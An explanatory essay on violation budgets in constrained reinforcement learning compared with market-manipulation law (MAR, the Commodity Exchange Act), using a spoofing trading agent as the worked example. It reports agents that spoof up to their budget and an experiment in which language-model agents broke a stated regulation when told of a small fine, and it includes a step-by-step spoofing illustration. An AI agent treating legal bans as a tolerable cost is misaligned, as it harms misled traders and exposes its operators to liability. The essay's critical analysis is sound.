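# Violation budgets in constrained reinforcement learning and the legal ban on market manipulation

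## What a violation budget is and what the law forbids

A violation budget is a number that a developer sets when training an AI agent. It limits how much of some unwanted conduct the agent may engage in on average. Such budgets are used in constrained reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can while keeping some measured cost at or below a ceiling. Researchers have applied these methods to robots, self-driving cars and medical treatment, and more recently to chatbots meant to be helpful without being harmful. A trading firm worried that its agent will learn on its own that market manipulation is profitable can record a cost each time the agent seems to manipulate the market, and train the agent to keep that cost within a budget.

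The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all forbid market manipulation, and for the most part attempts at it, without setting an amount that a trader may commit. A firm that trains its agent with a violation budget above zero therefore allows the agent, on average, some amount of conduct that the law forbids entirely. How much that matters, and whether writing the constraint differently would fix it, depends on exactly what the training problem requires of a policy and what the statutes forbid.

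### A trading agent and its budget

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state $s_t$ at each step $t$. For a trading agent, the state might include the prices and sizes of the orders now in the market, the agent's own holdings and open orders, and the time left until the close. The agent then takes an action $a_t$, either placing, changing or cancelling an order or doing nothing. The market moves to a new state, partly because of what the agent did, and the agent receives a reward $r_t$, here the profit or loss from that step. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, written $\pi$. A policy may be random, giving each available action a probability.

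A training algorithm, rather than a person, produces the policy. It runs the agent through many episodes and shifts the policy towards the actions that earned more reward. An episode is the period over which rewards and costs add up, here one trading day.

Nothing in this procedure separates a profit made by patient trading from a profit made by deceiving other traders. If deception pays, training strengthens it. The usual remedy is to add a constraint, which turns the problem into a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on the longer history.) Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give the standard definition, which adds a cost function and a threshold to the ordinary problem:

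$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} c_t\right] \le d.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for an average over all the days the policy could produce, given the randomness of the market and the policy. The expression on the left is the expected total reward, which training maximizes. The expression on the right is the expected total cost, which must not exceed the budget $d$.

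The cost signal $c_t$ is the number the training system records when it flags an action, or a run of actions, as manipulative. The simplest choice is 1 for a violation and 0 for anything else. Berducci and Grosu use this for their safety requirements because the user then only has to detect a violation, not grade it.

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later events count for less. With $\gamma = 0.999$, an event at the thousandth step of the day counts for about 0.37 of an event at the opening. Discounting is a common convenience for rewards, but applied to violations it oddly makes a manipulative order in the afternoon use up less of the budget than the same order in the morning. A firm can avoid this by not discounting violations. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) use separate discount factors for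 costs and rewards, and note that the main ideas carry over to problems without discounting. A trading day has a last step, so the sum stays finite even with $\gamma = 1$, the value used in the examples here.

With $\gamma = 1$ and a cost of 0 or 1, the budget $d$ is the largest number of recorded violations per day that the policy may produce on average. A budget of 2 allows two a day, and a budget of 0.1 allows one every ten trading days, or about 25 in a year of 250 trading days. Berducci and Grosu interpret their threshold as a limit on the (discounted) probability of failure, which they can do because their episodes end at the first violation, so each contains at most one. A trading day continues after a manipulative order, so its total can be well above one.

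A person or committee at the trading firm has to choose $d$, because neither the market data nor the algorithm supplies it. Berducci and Grosu describe it as "user-provided" and dependent on the application. In the formulation that Wachi and colleagues survey, the problem statement fixes both $d$ and the cost function before optimisation starts. Since $d$ is an upper limit, a policy that never manipulates satisfies the constraint for every $d$ of zero or more, but whether training ends at such a policy depends on the rewards.

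There are other ways to write a safety constraint, and Wachi and colleagues describe seven, including limits on the probability of a bad episode and limits that must hold with probability one. They say the expected-cost version is among the most popular because total cost has the same mathematical form as total reward. An algorithm can therefore combine the two into one sum, with a weight on each unit of cost, and then proceed much as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

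### Spoofing

Spoofing is the most natural form of manipulation for an agent that can only place and cancel orders. Most exchanges keep an order book, a list of offers to buy (bids) and to sell (asks) that nobody has yet accepted. Traders read it for signs of where the price is heading. A spoofer places orders intending to cancel them before anyone can trade against them, usually to feign supply or demand.

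Suppose the highest bid for a share is $10.00 and the lowest ask is $10.02. A trader who wants 1,000 shares could buy them at once for $10.02 each. Instead, the trader places a real order to buy 1,000 at $10.00, then offers 20,000 shares at $10.03, $10.04 and $10.05. Those offers are above the lowest ask, so they are unlikely to trade immediately, but they make it look as though heavy selling is coming. Some of the real sellers fear that the price will fall and accept $10.00. Once the purchase goes through, the trader cancels the offers to sell 20,000 shares. The trader has saved two cents a share, or $20 in total, at the expense of sellers misled by offers that were never meant to trade.

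The law firm Milbank's guide, *The Law Surrounding Spoofing in the Derivatives and Securities Markets*, describes the same sequence and adds a variant in which the trader first sells the instrument short to profit from the fall as well. Andrew Ceresney, then director of enforcement at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said in a 2015 speech quoted by Dolgopolov (2021) that the harm is that other people buy or sell "at prices that do not represent actual supply and demand". The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../* (2026) describe layering and spoofing together as placing multiple or large orders on one side of the book, often away from the best price, to execute a trade on the other side, and then removing those orders.

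Traders routinely cancel orders for legitimate reasons, such as when prices have moved or another order has already met their need. An order is a spoof if the trader intended to cancel it when placing it, and the messages sent to an exchange do not directly show that intent.

### The wording of the prohibitions

The European Union bans market manipulation in *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), known as the Market Abuse Regulation or MAR. Article 15 reads in full: "A person shall not engage in or attempt to engage in market manipulation." The ban on attempts matters for a learning agent because a spoof that fools nobody is still a breach, even though it earns nothing and training is therefore unlikely to reinforce it.

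Article 12(1)(a) defines manipulation to include entering into a transaction, placing an order or any other behaviour which "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about the supply of, demand for or price of a financial instrument. It also includes behaviour which "secures, or is likely to secure" a price "at an abnormal or artificial level". An exception applies if the trader proves both that there were legitimate reasons for the behaviour and that it conformed with a market practice the national regulator has formally accepted.

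Article 12(2)(c) applies the definition to order books and expressly names algorithms. It covers placing orders on a trading venue, "including any cancellation or modification thereof", by any means, including algorithmic and high-frequency strategies. It applies when the orders have one of the effects just described, or affect prices through deception, and do so in one of three ways: by disrupting or delaying the venue's trading system, by making genuine orders harder for others to identify (for instance by overloading the book), or by creating a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, "in particular by entering orders to initiate or exacerbate a trend". Being likely to do any of the three is enough. The spoof in the example above closely fits the third.

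This wording is still in force. The current consolidated text in the European Union's legal database is dated 5 June 2026, and the amendments since 2014, including the Listing Act of 2024, have not changed the wording of Articles 12 and 15. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2026) restates Article 12(1)(a) in the same terms. The United Kingdom kept the regulation when it left the Union, with Article 15 unchanged.

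American law covers market manipulation in several provisions, divided between derivatives and securities. Futures and swaps fall under the Commodity Exchange Act, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces. The Act's spoofing provision, section 4c(a)(5)(C), prohibits any conduct on a regulated market that amounts to spoofing, has the character of spoofing or commonly goes by that name among traders. It defines spoofing as placing a bid or offer "with the intent to cancel" it before anyone can trade against it.

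Section 6(c) of the same Act, headed *Prohibition regarding manipulation and false information* in the U.S. Code, is broader. Paragraph (1) forbids anyone to use, or attempt to use, "any manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" in connection with a swap, a futures contract or a sale of a commodity in interstate commerce, in breach of the CFTC's rules. Paragraph (3) more generally forbids anyone to "manipulate or attempt to manipulate the price" of a swap or commodity.

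In the US, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers manipulation of shares and other securities. Section 9(a)(2) forbids "a series of transactions" that creates actual or apparent active trading in a security, or raises or depresses its price, "for the purpose of inducing the purchase or sale of such security by others". Section 10(b) forbids using, in breach of SEC rules, any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. Congress used the same phrase in 2010 in section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act. King & Spalding's summary for practitioners, *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement*, lists both securities provisions among the laws that US authorities apply to spoofing. The US provisions differ from one another, and from MAR, in the state of mind that the authorities must prove.

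None of these texts sets a number or rate of violations below which manipulation is lawful. The CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), its guidance on section 4c(a)(5), states that spoofing does not require a pattern of activity and that "even a single instance of trading activity" can violate the law if the trader had the prohibited intent. Industry groups had asked the CFTC to exempt any order that ran some risk of execution, however brief, and any order that other traders had partly filled. The CFTC refused to treat even a partial fill as an automatic exemption.

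An offence under section 9(a)(2) requires a "series" of transactions, meaning more than one. This requirement does not permit a first manipulative trade, which may still fall under section 10(b).

MAR also has exemptions, which depend on the kind of conduct. Article 5 exempts certain share buy-backs and price stabilisation if the trading meets conditions on disclosure, price and, for buy-backs, volume. Article 13 does the same for accepted market practices. Traders may trade repeatedly within these exemptions, but even one act of manipulation outside them is prohibited. The drafters used a threshold in Article 17(2), which releases participants in the emission allowance market from a disclosure duty if their emissions stay under a set minimum, but they included no comparable threshold in Article 15's ban on manipulation.

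The number of violations does matter later, when an authority sets the penalty. For manipulation or attempted manipulation, Section 6(c) of the Commodity Exchange Act lets the CFTC impose a civil penalty "for each such violation", starting with the first. The maximum for each is $1 million (since raised for inflation) or triple the trader's gain, whichever is greater.

### Where the constraint and the prohibition differ

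Set side by side, the CMDP and the statutes come apart in three places.

The constraint $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\sum c_t] \le d$ limits an average over all the days a policy might produce, whereas the prohibition in Article 15 applies to single acts. An agent with a budget of 0.1 that spoofs this morning may be within its constraint, but its good conduct on other mornings has no bearing on whether the spoof was unlawful. An average also shows little about how violations cluster, since one spoof every day and ten spoofs every tenth day both have a mean of one per day. Using the day as the unit is also the firm's choice. The European Commission now states that regulators and firms may assess the indicators of manipulation over periods longer or shorter than a trading day, particularly for algorithmic trading. That amendment took effect on 5 August 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations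 on disclosures and trading under MAR published in OJ* (2026).

A positive budget also permits some manipulation, though the law permits none. For any $d$ above zero, some policies that satisfy the constraint manipulate the market, and the algorithm may select one of them if it earns more. Replacing the average with a daily cap would not solve this problem, since a cap of one spoof per day would still allow a spoof every day.

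Finally, the constraint applies to a recorded signal, while liability depends on a legal finding. The cost $c_t$ comes from a detector, perhaps a program that flags large orders cancelled within a second of a trade on the other side of the book. A regulator or court considers more than that. The CFTC says it will weigh the market context, the person's pattern of trading, including how orders were filled, and other relevant facts. It also says that cancelling an order in good faith as part of a real attempt to trade is not a violation. A detector can therefore record a cost for lawful conduct and miss unlawful conduct, and $d$ limits only what the detector records. MAR also imposes a duty that arises before any finding. Under Article 16(2), a firm that professionally arranges or executes transactions must notify the regulator without delay once it reasonably suspects that an order could be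 manipulation or attempted manipulation. Merely adding such an event to a running total during training is a very different response.

### The example agent

A small example shows what a given budget does. An agent earns 10 a day from honest trading. Each spoof adds 20, the saving in the order-book example if the unit is a dollar. The agent can fit in at most ten spoofs a day, because each time it needs to place the false orders, wait for other traders to react, and cancel. If the agent spoofs $k$ times in a day, where $k$ is a whole number from 0 to 10, its reward for that day is $10 + 20k$.

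The detector in the example is perfect: every spoof adds exactly 1 to the day's cost and nothing else adds anything. The policy then comes down to a choice of how likely each value of $k$ is to be, and the training problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,10 + 20k\,] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,k\,] \le d.$$

The example simplifies real markets, where the tenth spoof of the day would probably earn less than the first as other traders caught on, and its reward includes no fine for being caught. The perfect detector is the least realistic assumption, and it makes the firm look better than it would in practice, since no real surveillance system could match it. But it also makes recorded violations equal actual violations, so any remaining problem must come from the average and the size of $d$.

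## The view that a positive budget is permission to manipulate

On one view, a firm that trains a trading agent with a budget above zero has given it permission to manipulate the market up to that amount, because the firm has chosen how many offences it will accept in exchange for profit. The firm is like a desk head who tells a trader to spoof about once a month and no more. On this view, it makes no difference that engineers may call the budget a constraint or a safety limit.

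A positive budget is not unusual in constrained reinforcement learning. *SHAPO* (2026), which proposes a method for keeping agents safer while they explore, defines the problem with a threshold above zero. The view has force because, if manipulation is profitable, the agent's best policy uses the whole budget.

### Why the best policy uses the whole budget

Write $R$ for the day's total reward and $C$ for its total cost, so that the constraint is $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$. The usual method replaces the constraint with a penalty inside the objective, which gives an expression called the Lagrangian:

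$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] - d), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

$\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, which *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) calls a "penalty coefficient". $L$ falls by $\lambda$ for each unit of expected cost above the budget and rises by $\lambda$ for each unit below. The algorithm looks for the policy that maximizes $L$ and the multiplier that minimizes that maximum.

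To see why this solves the original problem, let $V(d)$ be the best expected reward available within the budget. For any policy within the budget, $\mathbb{E}[C] - d$ is zero or negative, so the penalty term can only add to $L$. The maximum of $L$ is therefore at least $V(d)$, whatever the multiplier. For problems of this kind there is also a multiplier $\lambda^*$ at which the two are equal. It exists because an agent can mix policies, following one on some randomly chosen days and another on the rest, and so reach any average of their costs and rewards. (The argument also needs a policy whose cost is strictly below the budget. Honest trading is one whenever $d$ is above zero.)

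Now let $\pi^*$ be the best policy within the budget. Then

$$V(d) = \max_\pi L(\pi, \lambda^*) \;\ge\; L(\pi^*, \lambda^*) = V(d) - \lambda^*(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[C] - d) \;\ge\; V(d).$$

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so every step in it must be an equality, and that leaves

$$\lambda^*(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[C] - d) = 0.$$

This condition is called complementary slackness. Either the multiplier is zero and $\pi^*$ would be the best policy even without the constraint, or the expected cost equals $d$. So if the most profitable policy would exceed the budget, the best permitted policy manipulates right up to the limit.

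*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a close analogue, a factory that maximizes profit under a carbon budget of 31.35. An agent trained without the constraint emitted 99.08. The best policy under the constraint chooses randomly between dirty and clean energy in one state and makes a fixed choice in every other state. Randomizing lets a policy use exactly its budget when fixed choices would either exceed it or leave some of it unused.

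Training also pushes an agent's violations up to the budget when they fall below it. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the standard update raises the multiplier when cost is over the threshold and lowers it when cost is under, which gives the main reward more weight in the optimisation. If a trading agent spoofs less than its budget allows, the penalty for spoofing falls. Once the penalty is smaller than the profit from a spoof, training reinforces spoofing again. Real algorithms only approximate the optimum (in the carbon example the learned multiplier settled 16.7% above the correct value), so a trained agent may end up somewhat above or below its budget.

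### The price of one more violation

The multiplier also measures what a larger budget would be worth to the firm. Keep $\lambda^*$ fixed and change the budget from $d$ to $d'$. The maximum of $L$ changes by $\lambda^*(d' - d)$, and it is still at least as large as the best reward within the new budget, so

$$V(d') \le V(d) + \lambda^*(d' - d).$$

The right-hand side is a straight line that touches the curve $V$ at $d$ and never falls below the curve. If the curve is smooth at $d$, its slope there is therefore $\lambda^*$, which economists call a shadow price.

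*CLAUSE* (2025) states the same result for an AI system that searches a network of linked facts under limits on computing effort. Each multiplier is the gain in accuracy from slightly relaxing one limit. *Next Best Action* (2026), which applies constrained reinforcement learning to business decisions such as customer incentives, describes the multiplier on total spending as "the return on the next budget dollar". For the trading agent, the multiplier is the profit from one more permitted act of manipulation. The training problem treats manipulation like computing time or marketing money, as a scarce input to use wherever it earns most.

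A budget and a fixed penalty per violation are thus two forms of the same trade-off. The term $\lambda d$ in the Lagrangian is the same for every policy, so for a given $\lambda$, maximizing $L$ is equivalent to maximizing $\mathbb{E}[R - \lambda C]$, the objective of an agent that has no budget but receives a penalty of $\lambda$ for each violation. A firm can choose a point on the curve between profit and manipulation by setting either the budget $d$ or the penalty $\lambda$.

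The firm may be able to move along that curve after training. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies that take the threshold as an input, so that an operator can change it without retraining. One use they had in mind was self-driving, where a car might need a different threshold on an empty highway than in a crowded city. They also note that stricter thresholds typically mean lower rewards. In a trading agent, the same method would let someone at the firm decide each day how much manipulation to allow.

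### The example agent with a budget of 0.05

The example agent earns 10 a day from honest trading and 20 from each of up to ten spoofs. Suppose the firm sets $d = 0.05$, or one spoof every twenty trading days. The Lagrangian is

$$L = 10 + 20\,\mathbb{E}[k] - \lambda(\mathbb{E}[k] - 0.05) = 10 + (20 - \lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[k] + 0.05\lambda.$$

The agent does best by spoofing ten times a day if $\lambda$ is below 20, and by never spoofing if $\lambda$ is above 20. At $\lambda = 20$ it is indifferent, and the budget sets the average at 0.05 spoofs a day. So $\lambda^* = 20$, the profit from one spoof, and expected profit is $10 + 20 \times 0.05 = 11$ a day. Over a year of 250 trading days, the agent commits 12.5 spoofs on average and earns an extra 250 from them.

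The budget doesn't determine how those spoofs are spread across days. If the agent spoofs once a day on a randomly chosen 5% of days, the chance of a year without any is $0.95^{250}$, or about 3 in a million. It would earn the same on average by spoofing ten times a day on 0.5% of days, and then about 29% of years would have no spoofs. The first pattern is more likely in a real market, where later spoofs in a day would earn less. A firm that trains this agent and runs it for a year should therefore expect it to break the law.

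The total also grows with the number of agents, because each has its own budget. The table assumes that every agent spoofs at most once a day, independently of the others.

| Agents, each with $d = 0.05$ | Expected spoofs per year | Chance that a given day has none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 95% |
| 20 | 250 | 36% |
| 100 | 1,250 | 0.6% |

Copies of one policy trading in the same market might well spoof on the same days, which would change the last column but not the middle one. A budget that looks negligible for a single agent can amount to several offences a day across a firm. To keep the expected total for 100 agents the same as for one, the firm would have to cut each agent's budget to 0.0005.

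The agent spoofs because a policy with 12.5 spoofs a year scores higher on the firm's chosen objective than a policy with none. None of these spoofs is a mistake, since the example's detector is perfect and the agent could trade honestly every day by giving up 1 a day in profit.

### Prices, sanctions and the "bad man"

Legal theorists have long distinguished a price from a sanction. *Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) defines a price as what someone pays to do what is permitted, and a sanction as what someone suffers for doing what is forbidden. The two can involve the same sum of money, but according to a summary of the article on the website Living Economics, a person's costs jump on entering the forbidden zone under a sanction and do not jump under a price.

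The law puts a jump between zero violations and one, but neither form of the training problem has a jump there. The penalty form subtracts the same $\lambda$ for every violation, which makes $\lambda$ a price in Cooter's sense. The budget form has a jump at $d$, because it rules out policies over that limit however much they earn. Below $d$, the agent incurs no penalty for manipulation. The firm has in effect moved the start of the forbidden zone to 12.5 spoofs a year.

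$\lambda$ is only loosely a price, because nobody receives it. When a court lets a factory keep polluting as long as it compensates its neighbours, the neighbours receive the money. $\lambda$ exists only during training, and it doesn't compensate the sellers whom a spoof misled. It doesn't measure the harm they suffer either. If each spoof earned 200 instead of 20, $\lambda^*$ would rise to 200 and the agent would spoof exactly as often.

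The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described the attitude behind such a calculation in 1897, when he advised anyone who wanted to know the law, and nothing else, to look at it as a "bad man" would, a man "who cares only for the material consequences which such knowledge enables him to predict". *Models of Morality in Law and Economics* (Cooter, 1998) identifies the bad man with the rational actor of economics, who treats law as "an obstacle or an instrument, not a value". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart contrasted this attitude with what he called the internal point of view. People who take it accept a rule as a standard for judging their own and others' conduct, whether or not anyone will punish a breach.

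In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) apply this contrast to the design of AI agents. They call an agent that obeys its principal without regard to the law an "AI henchman". Like the bad man, it breaks the law whenever it expects the gains to exceed the losses. They argue that, at least in high-stakes settings, developers should instead build agents that treat legal duties as binding. The proposal concerns only how an agent behaves, so the agent needs no conscience. They worry mainly about AI agents in government, but part of their argument concerns companies. They point out that human agents have a duty to obey only lawful instructions, and that directors who intentionally cause their company to break the law breach their duty of good faith. An employee would therefore have no duty to obey a desk head's order to spoof once a month. A trained agent cannot refuse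 in the same way, because the budget is part of the objective that produced its policy.

The example agent is worse than even the bad man, who responds to real penalties. The CFTC can seek $1 million or more for each act of manipulation. If the agent's unit is a dollar, spoofing to gain $20 loses money on average once the chance of paying such a fine exceeds 1 in 50,000. A firm that cared only about profit might well decide never to spoof. But the agent's reward includes no fine, so it spoofs 12.5 times a year whatever the penalty. If the firm deducted expected fines from the reward and they outweighed the gain, $\lambda^*$ would be zero and the agent would leave its budget unused, though the budget would still permit spoofing.

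Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, lists several scholars, including Bryan Casey, who have proposed building AI systems that respond to legal incentives as Holmes's bad man does. Kolt doubts that this will work, partly because developers may not want to build in sanctions that cost them money, and partly because it is unclear whether sanctions would deter AI agents at all. But Kolt also thinks that building the internal point of view into an agent is an open problem, since agents tend to find shortcuts that satisfy a measurement without doing what its designers intended.

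In people, the two attitudes differ less than the theory suggests. *Norms in Law and Economics* observes that the perfect bad man is untypical, because most people care about ethical rules or about others who do. Cooter, in *Expressive Law and Economics*, says that a person who has internalized a norm faces a psychological penalty for breaking it, in addition to any legal penalty. A human trader told to spoof no more than once a month might never do it. An agent trained only on profit and a cost signal has no such reluctance, so the firm should expect it to spoof as much as the budget permits.

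### What happens when language-model agents are told the fine

The argument so far follows from how the training problem is formulated. An experiment on language models suggests that attaching a number to a violation can have a similar effect on agents that read their rules in plain English.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models act as purchasing assistants at a simulated company. Each had to recommend one of five suppliers of printer toner. Three suppliers had no environmental certificate, charged $2,800 to $3,100 and delivered quickly. The two certified suppliers charged $5,200 and $5,800 and took about a week. The instructions mentioned an environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000, worded as a command, as neutral information or as optional. They also mentioned either no fine or one of three fines, each with a rough likelihood of an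 audit. The researchers ran every combination 25 times per model.

When the rule was a command and the instructions mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models chose a certified supplier every time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely but possible and that the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for its Gemma 4. With a likely audit and a fine of $7,200, both returned to 100%. For these two models, a small fine produced far more violations than no fine. Similarly, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) found that parents collected their children late from daycare more often after the daycare began to fine them.

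The paper's introduction describes a substantial fall across all the models, but under the command wording five stayed at 100% with the small fine, and some of the other drops were too small to mean much with 25 trials each. The fall was more widespread under the neutral wording, where xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast went from 60% to 8% and DeepSeek V3.2 from 71% to 20%. In 96% of the violations that the researchers classified, the response mentioned the rule, so the models had not simply overlooked it.

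Another condition is closer to a violation budget because the company itself told the agent how to weigh the law. A board policy told the assistant to count fines as part of the cost of a purchase, and not to let them override cost savings "where the expected fine cost is below the compliance premium". Under the neutral wording with no fine, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, otherwise one of the most obedient models, dropped from 100% compliance to 0%. Five models complied at most 4% of the time even when the large fine was likely. The researchers estimated the expected fine in that case at $5,760, well above the $2,400 saved by choosing the cheapest supplier. Under the policy, the assistant should therefore have obeyed the law, so those models broke the rule well beyond what the board had allowed.

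Okamoto and colleagues studied purchasing, and they changed the models' instructions rather than their training, so their results cannot show how a trading agent with a budget would behave. The results are relevant to a firm that uses a language model to trade and plans to state its tolerance for violations in the instructions. With some models, stating that tolerance could itself cause violations.

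### Whether a cap is different from a price

A defender of budgets can object that the comparison with prices leaves out the main reason to use a budget, which is that it limits how much manipulation there can be. A price lets anyone who pays it manipulate as often as they like.

The example agent shows this difference. Suppose the firm sets a fixed penalty of 30 per spoof and no budget. While a spoof earns 20, the agent never spoofs. If market conditions change so that a spoof earns 40, retraining produces an agent that spoofs ten times a day, or 2,500 times a year. With a budget of 0.05, the same change raises $\lambda^*$ from 20 to 40 but leaves the average at 12.5 spoofs a year, which is 99.5% fewer than the agent would commit without any constraint. Governments face a similar choice between taxing emissions and capping them, and a cap is safer for anyone who cares mainly about the quantity.

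But the cap holds only on average. If the example agent spoofs ten times a day on 0.5% of days, it will spoof 30 or more times in about 13% of years without violating its budget of 12.5 spoofs a year on average.

The cap also works as a target, which makes the budget worse than the fixed penalty when a spoof earns 20. The agent never spoofs under the fixed penalty of 30, but it spoofs 12.5 times a year under the budget, because training lowers the penalty until the agent uses its full allowance.

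A limit on quantity can still be a permission. A fishing quota caps the catch, but it also entitles the boat to fish. The objection shows that a budget resembles a quota more than a price, but under market abuse law traders can neither manipulate up to a quota nor pay for the right to do it. A desk head who allows one spoof a month has also set a cap, but has not forbidden spoofing. Whether a court would treat the number as evidence of intent is a separate question.

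The view depends on the agent being able to avoid all violations. In the example it can, and the firm gives up 1 a day if it does. If some violations would remain however hard the firm trained against them, a positive budget might reflect the limits of the agent's control rather than a decision to allow violations for profit.

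## The view that a positive budget is an engineering tolerance

On a second view, a violation budget is an engineering tolerance. Engineers expect the things they build to fail sometimes, and they write down how much failure they will accept. A factory that makes 10-millimetre steel pins may ship any pin between 9.95 and 10.05 millimetres, but this does not mean that it wants its pins to be the wrong size. On this view, the firm would likewise prefer an agent that never manipulates the market, but it knows that it cannot guarantee one, so it records how much manipulation it will accept.

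### A training parameter is not an offence

Setting a violation budget of 0.05 in a training script does not breach Article 15 of MAR, because it is neither market manipulation nor an attempt at it. A firm can train its agent in a simulator, where spoof orders mislead no one because they never reach other traders. Regulators examine orders in a real market, and an order that sends a false signal does so whether the firm trained with a budget of 0.05, a budget of zero or no constraint.

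The firm can also prevent violations after training by putting software between the agent and the exchange that checks each order and blocks suspicious ones. If such a filter stopped 99% of the example agent's spoofs, the number would fall from 12.5 a year to 0.125, or one every eight years. A firm that trained with a budget of zero but missed that target and had no filter could easily have more violations.

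Filtering orders is harder than detecting manipulation in training, though, because a filter must work before the order leaves the firm, when there is no record yet of which orders the agent will cancel that day. Blocking an order may not remove all liability, because recital 41 in MAR's preamble gives an instruction to trade that is "not acted upon" as an example of a possible attempt at manipulation. It is unclear whether that would cover an order stopped by the firm's own software.

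This argument establishes that choosing $d$ is not itself manipulation, although the choice may be evidence of what the firm intended. But the argument concerns only when an offence happens, and gives no reason to think that the spoofs that do reach the market are lawful.

### No trading firm can promise zero

Firms that employ human traders cannot guarantee a clean record either, and nobody would say that a bank has permitted spoofing merely because it knows that one of its traders might someday do it. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), examined how principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, control their algorithms. *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters, reports that most of the ten firms understood their duties well, but that the FCA found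 weaknesses in governance, testing, deployment and surveillance for market abuse.

Testing cannot show that the violation rate is zero. Suppose each day has the same independent chance $p$ of a violation. The chance of seeing none in $n$ test days is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. So after 3,000 clean test days, or twelve years of trading, a firm can rule out with 95% confidence only rates above about 0.001 a day, which is one violation every four years. More clean days lower that limit but never bring it to zero. The calculation also assumes that the real market behaves like the test.

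Defenders of budgets can add that if some rate of manipulation is inevitable, stating it is more honest. A firm with no written budget still influences how often its agent manipulates when it decides how large a penalty to use in training, how sensitive to make its surveillance, and how many compliance staff to hire. Those choices imply a tolerance that nobody has approved. Once the firm writes the number down, directors can question it, auditors can compare it with what the agent did, and the firm can lower it each year.

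### Unavoidable and chosen violations

The comparison with the factory fails because the two processes aim at different things. The factory sets its machine to 10 millimetres and uses the tolerance afterwards, to decide which pins to reject. Constrained training uses the budget while shaping the policy, and when manipulation is profitable, the best policy uses the whole budget. The factory would be doing the same if it set its machine to 9.95 millimetres to save steel.

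Changing the example agent separates accidental violations from deliberate ones. Suppose the agent now commits an average of 0.02 accidental violations on each day it trades, by placing orders that mislead other traders but earn it nothing. However the firm trains it, the agent can avoid these violations only by staying out of the market. It can still earn 20 from each deliberate spoof.

| Budget $d$ | Accidental violations per year | Spoofs for profit per year | Expected profit per day |
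|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 7.5 | 10.6 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a budget of 0.05, the agent could have avoided more than half of its violations by giving up 0.6 a day. The tolerance argument covers only the other 5 a year, so it doesn't support a budget above 0.02. Below 0.02, the agent has to stop trading on some days (half of them at 0.01), so "no firm can promise zero" is true only of firms that keep trading.

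The multiplier $\lambda^*$ shows where the budget stops covering accidental violations and starts allowing spoofs. Below a budget of 0.02, an extra unit of budget is worth 500, because it lets the agent trade honestly on 50 more days. Above 0.02, it is worth only 20, the profit from one spoof. A real firm would not know the accidental rate in advance, and its profit curve would bend less sharply, but a multiplier close to the profit from one spoof would be a warning that the agent is using its budget for spoofing.

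A firm that wants a real tolerance can apply it after training. The firm would train the agent to manipulate as little as possible, measure how often it still does, and refuse to deploy it if the rate exceeds a set limit. Because the limit would be applied only after training, nothing in training would push the agent to manipulate up to it.

### What the control duties require

This view has some legal support, because regulators do not expect perfect controls. Article 16 of the European Union's MAR requires operators of trading venues to have "effective arrangements, systems and procedures" aimed at preventing and detecting manipulation. Firms required to report suspicious orders must also have effective arrangements for detecting them.

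Firms that trade by algorithm have further duties under Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment firms and trading venues. They need effective systems and risk controls, including controls to ensure that nobody can use their trading systems for a purpose contrary to MAR. RTS 6, a technical standard that the United Kingdom kept when it left the EU, sets out the details. The standard is part of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016). The regulation's explanatory memorandum justifies these duties on the ground that algorithmic trading carries risks that "deserve specific attention and regulation".

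Under RTS 6, before an algorithm goes live, the firm must test it away from its live systems and a person designated by senior management must authorise its use. The firm's methods must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in an unintended manner, obeys the rules of each trading venue and does not contribute to disorderly trading. The firm must also set limits in advance on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it takes and the number of venues it uses.

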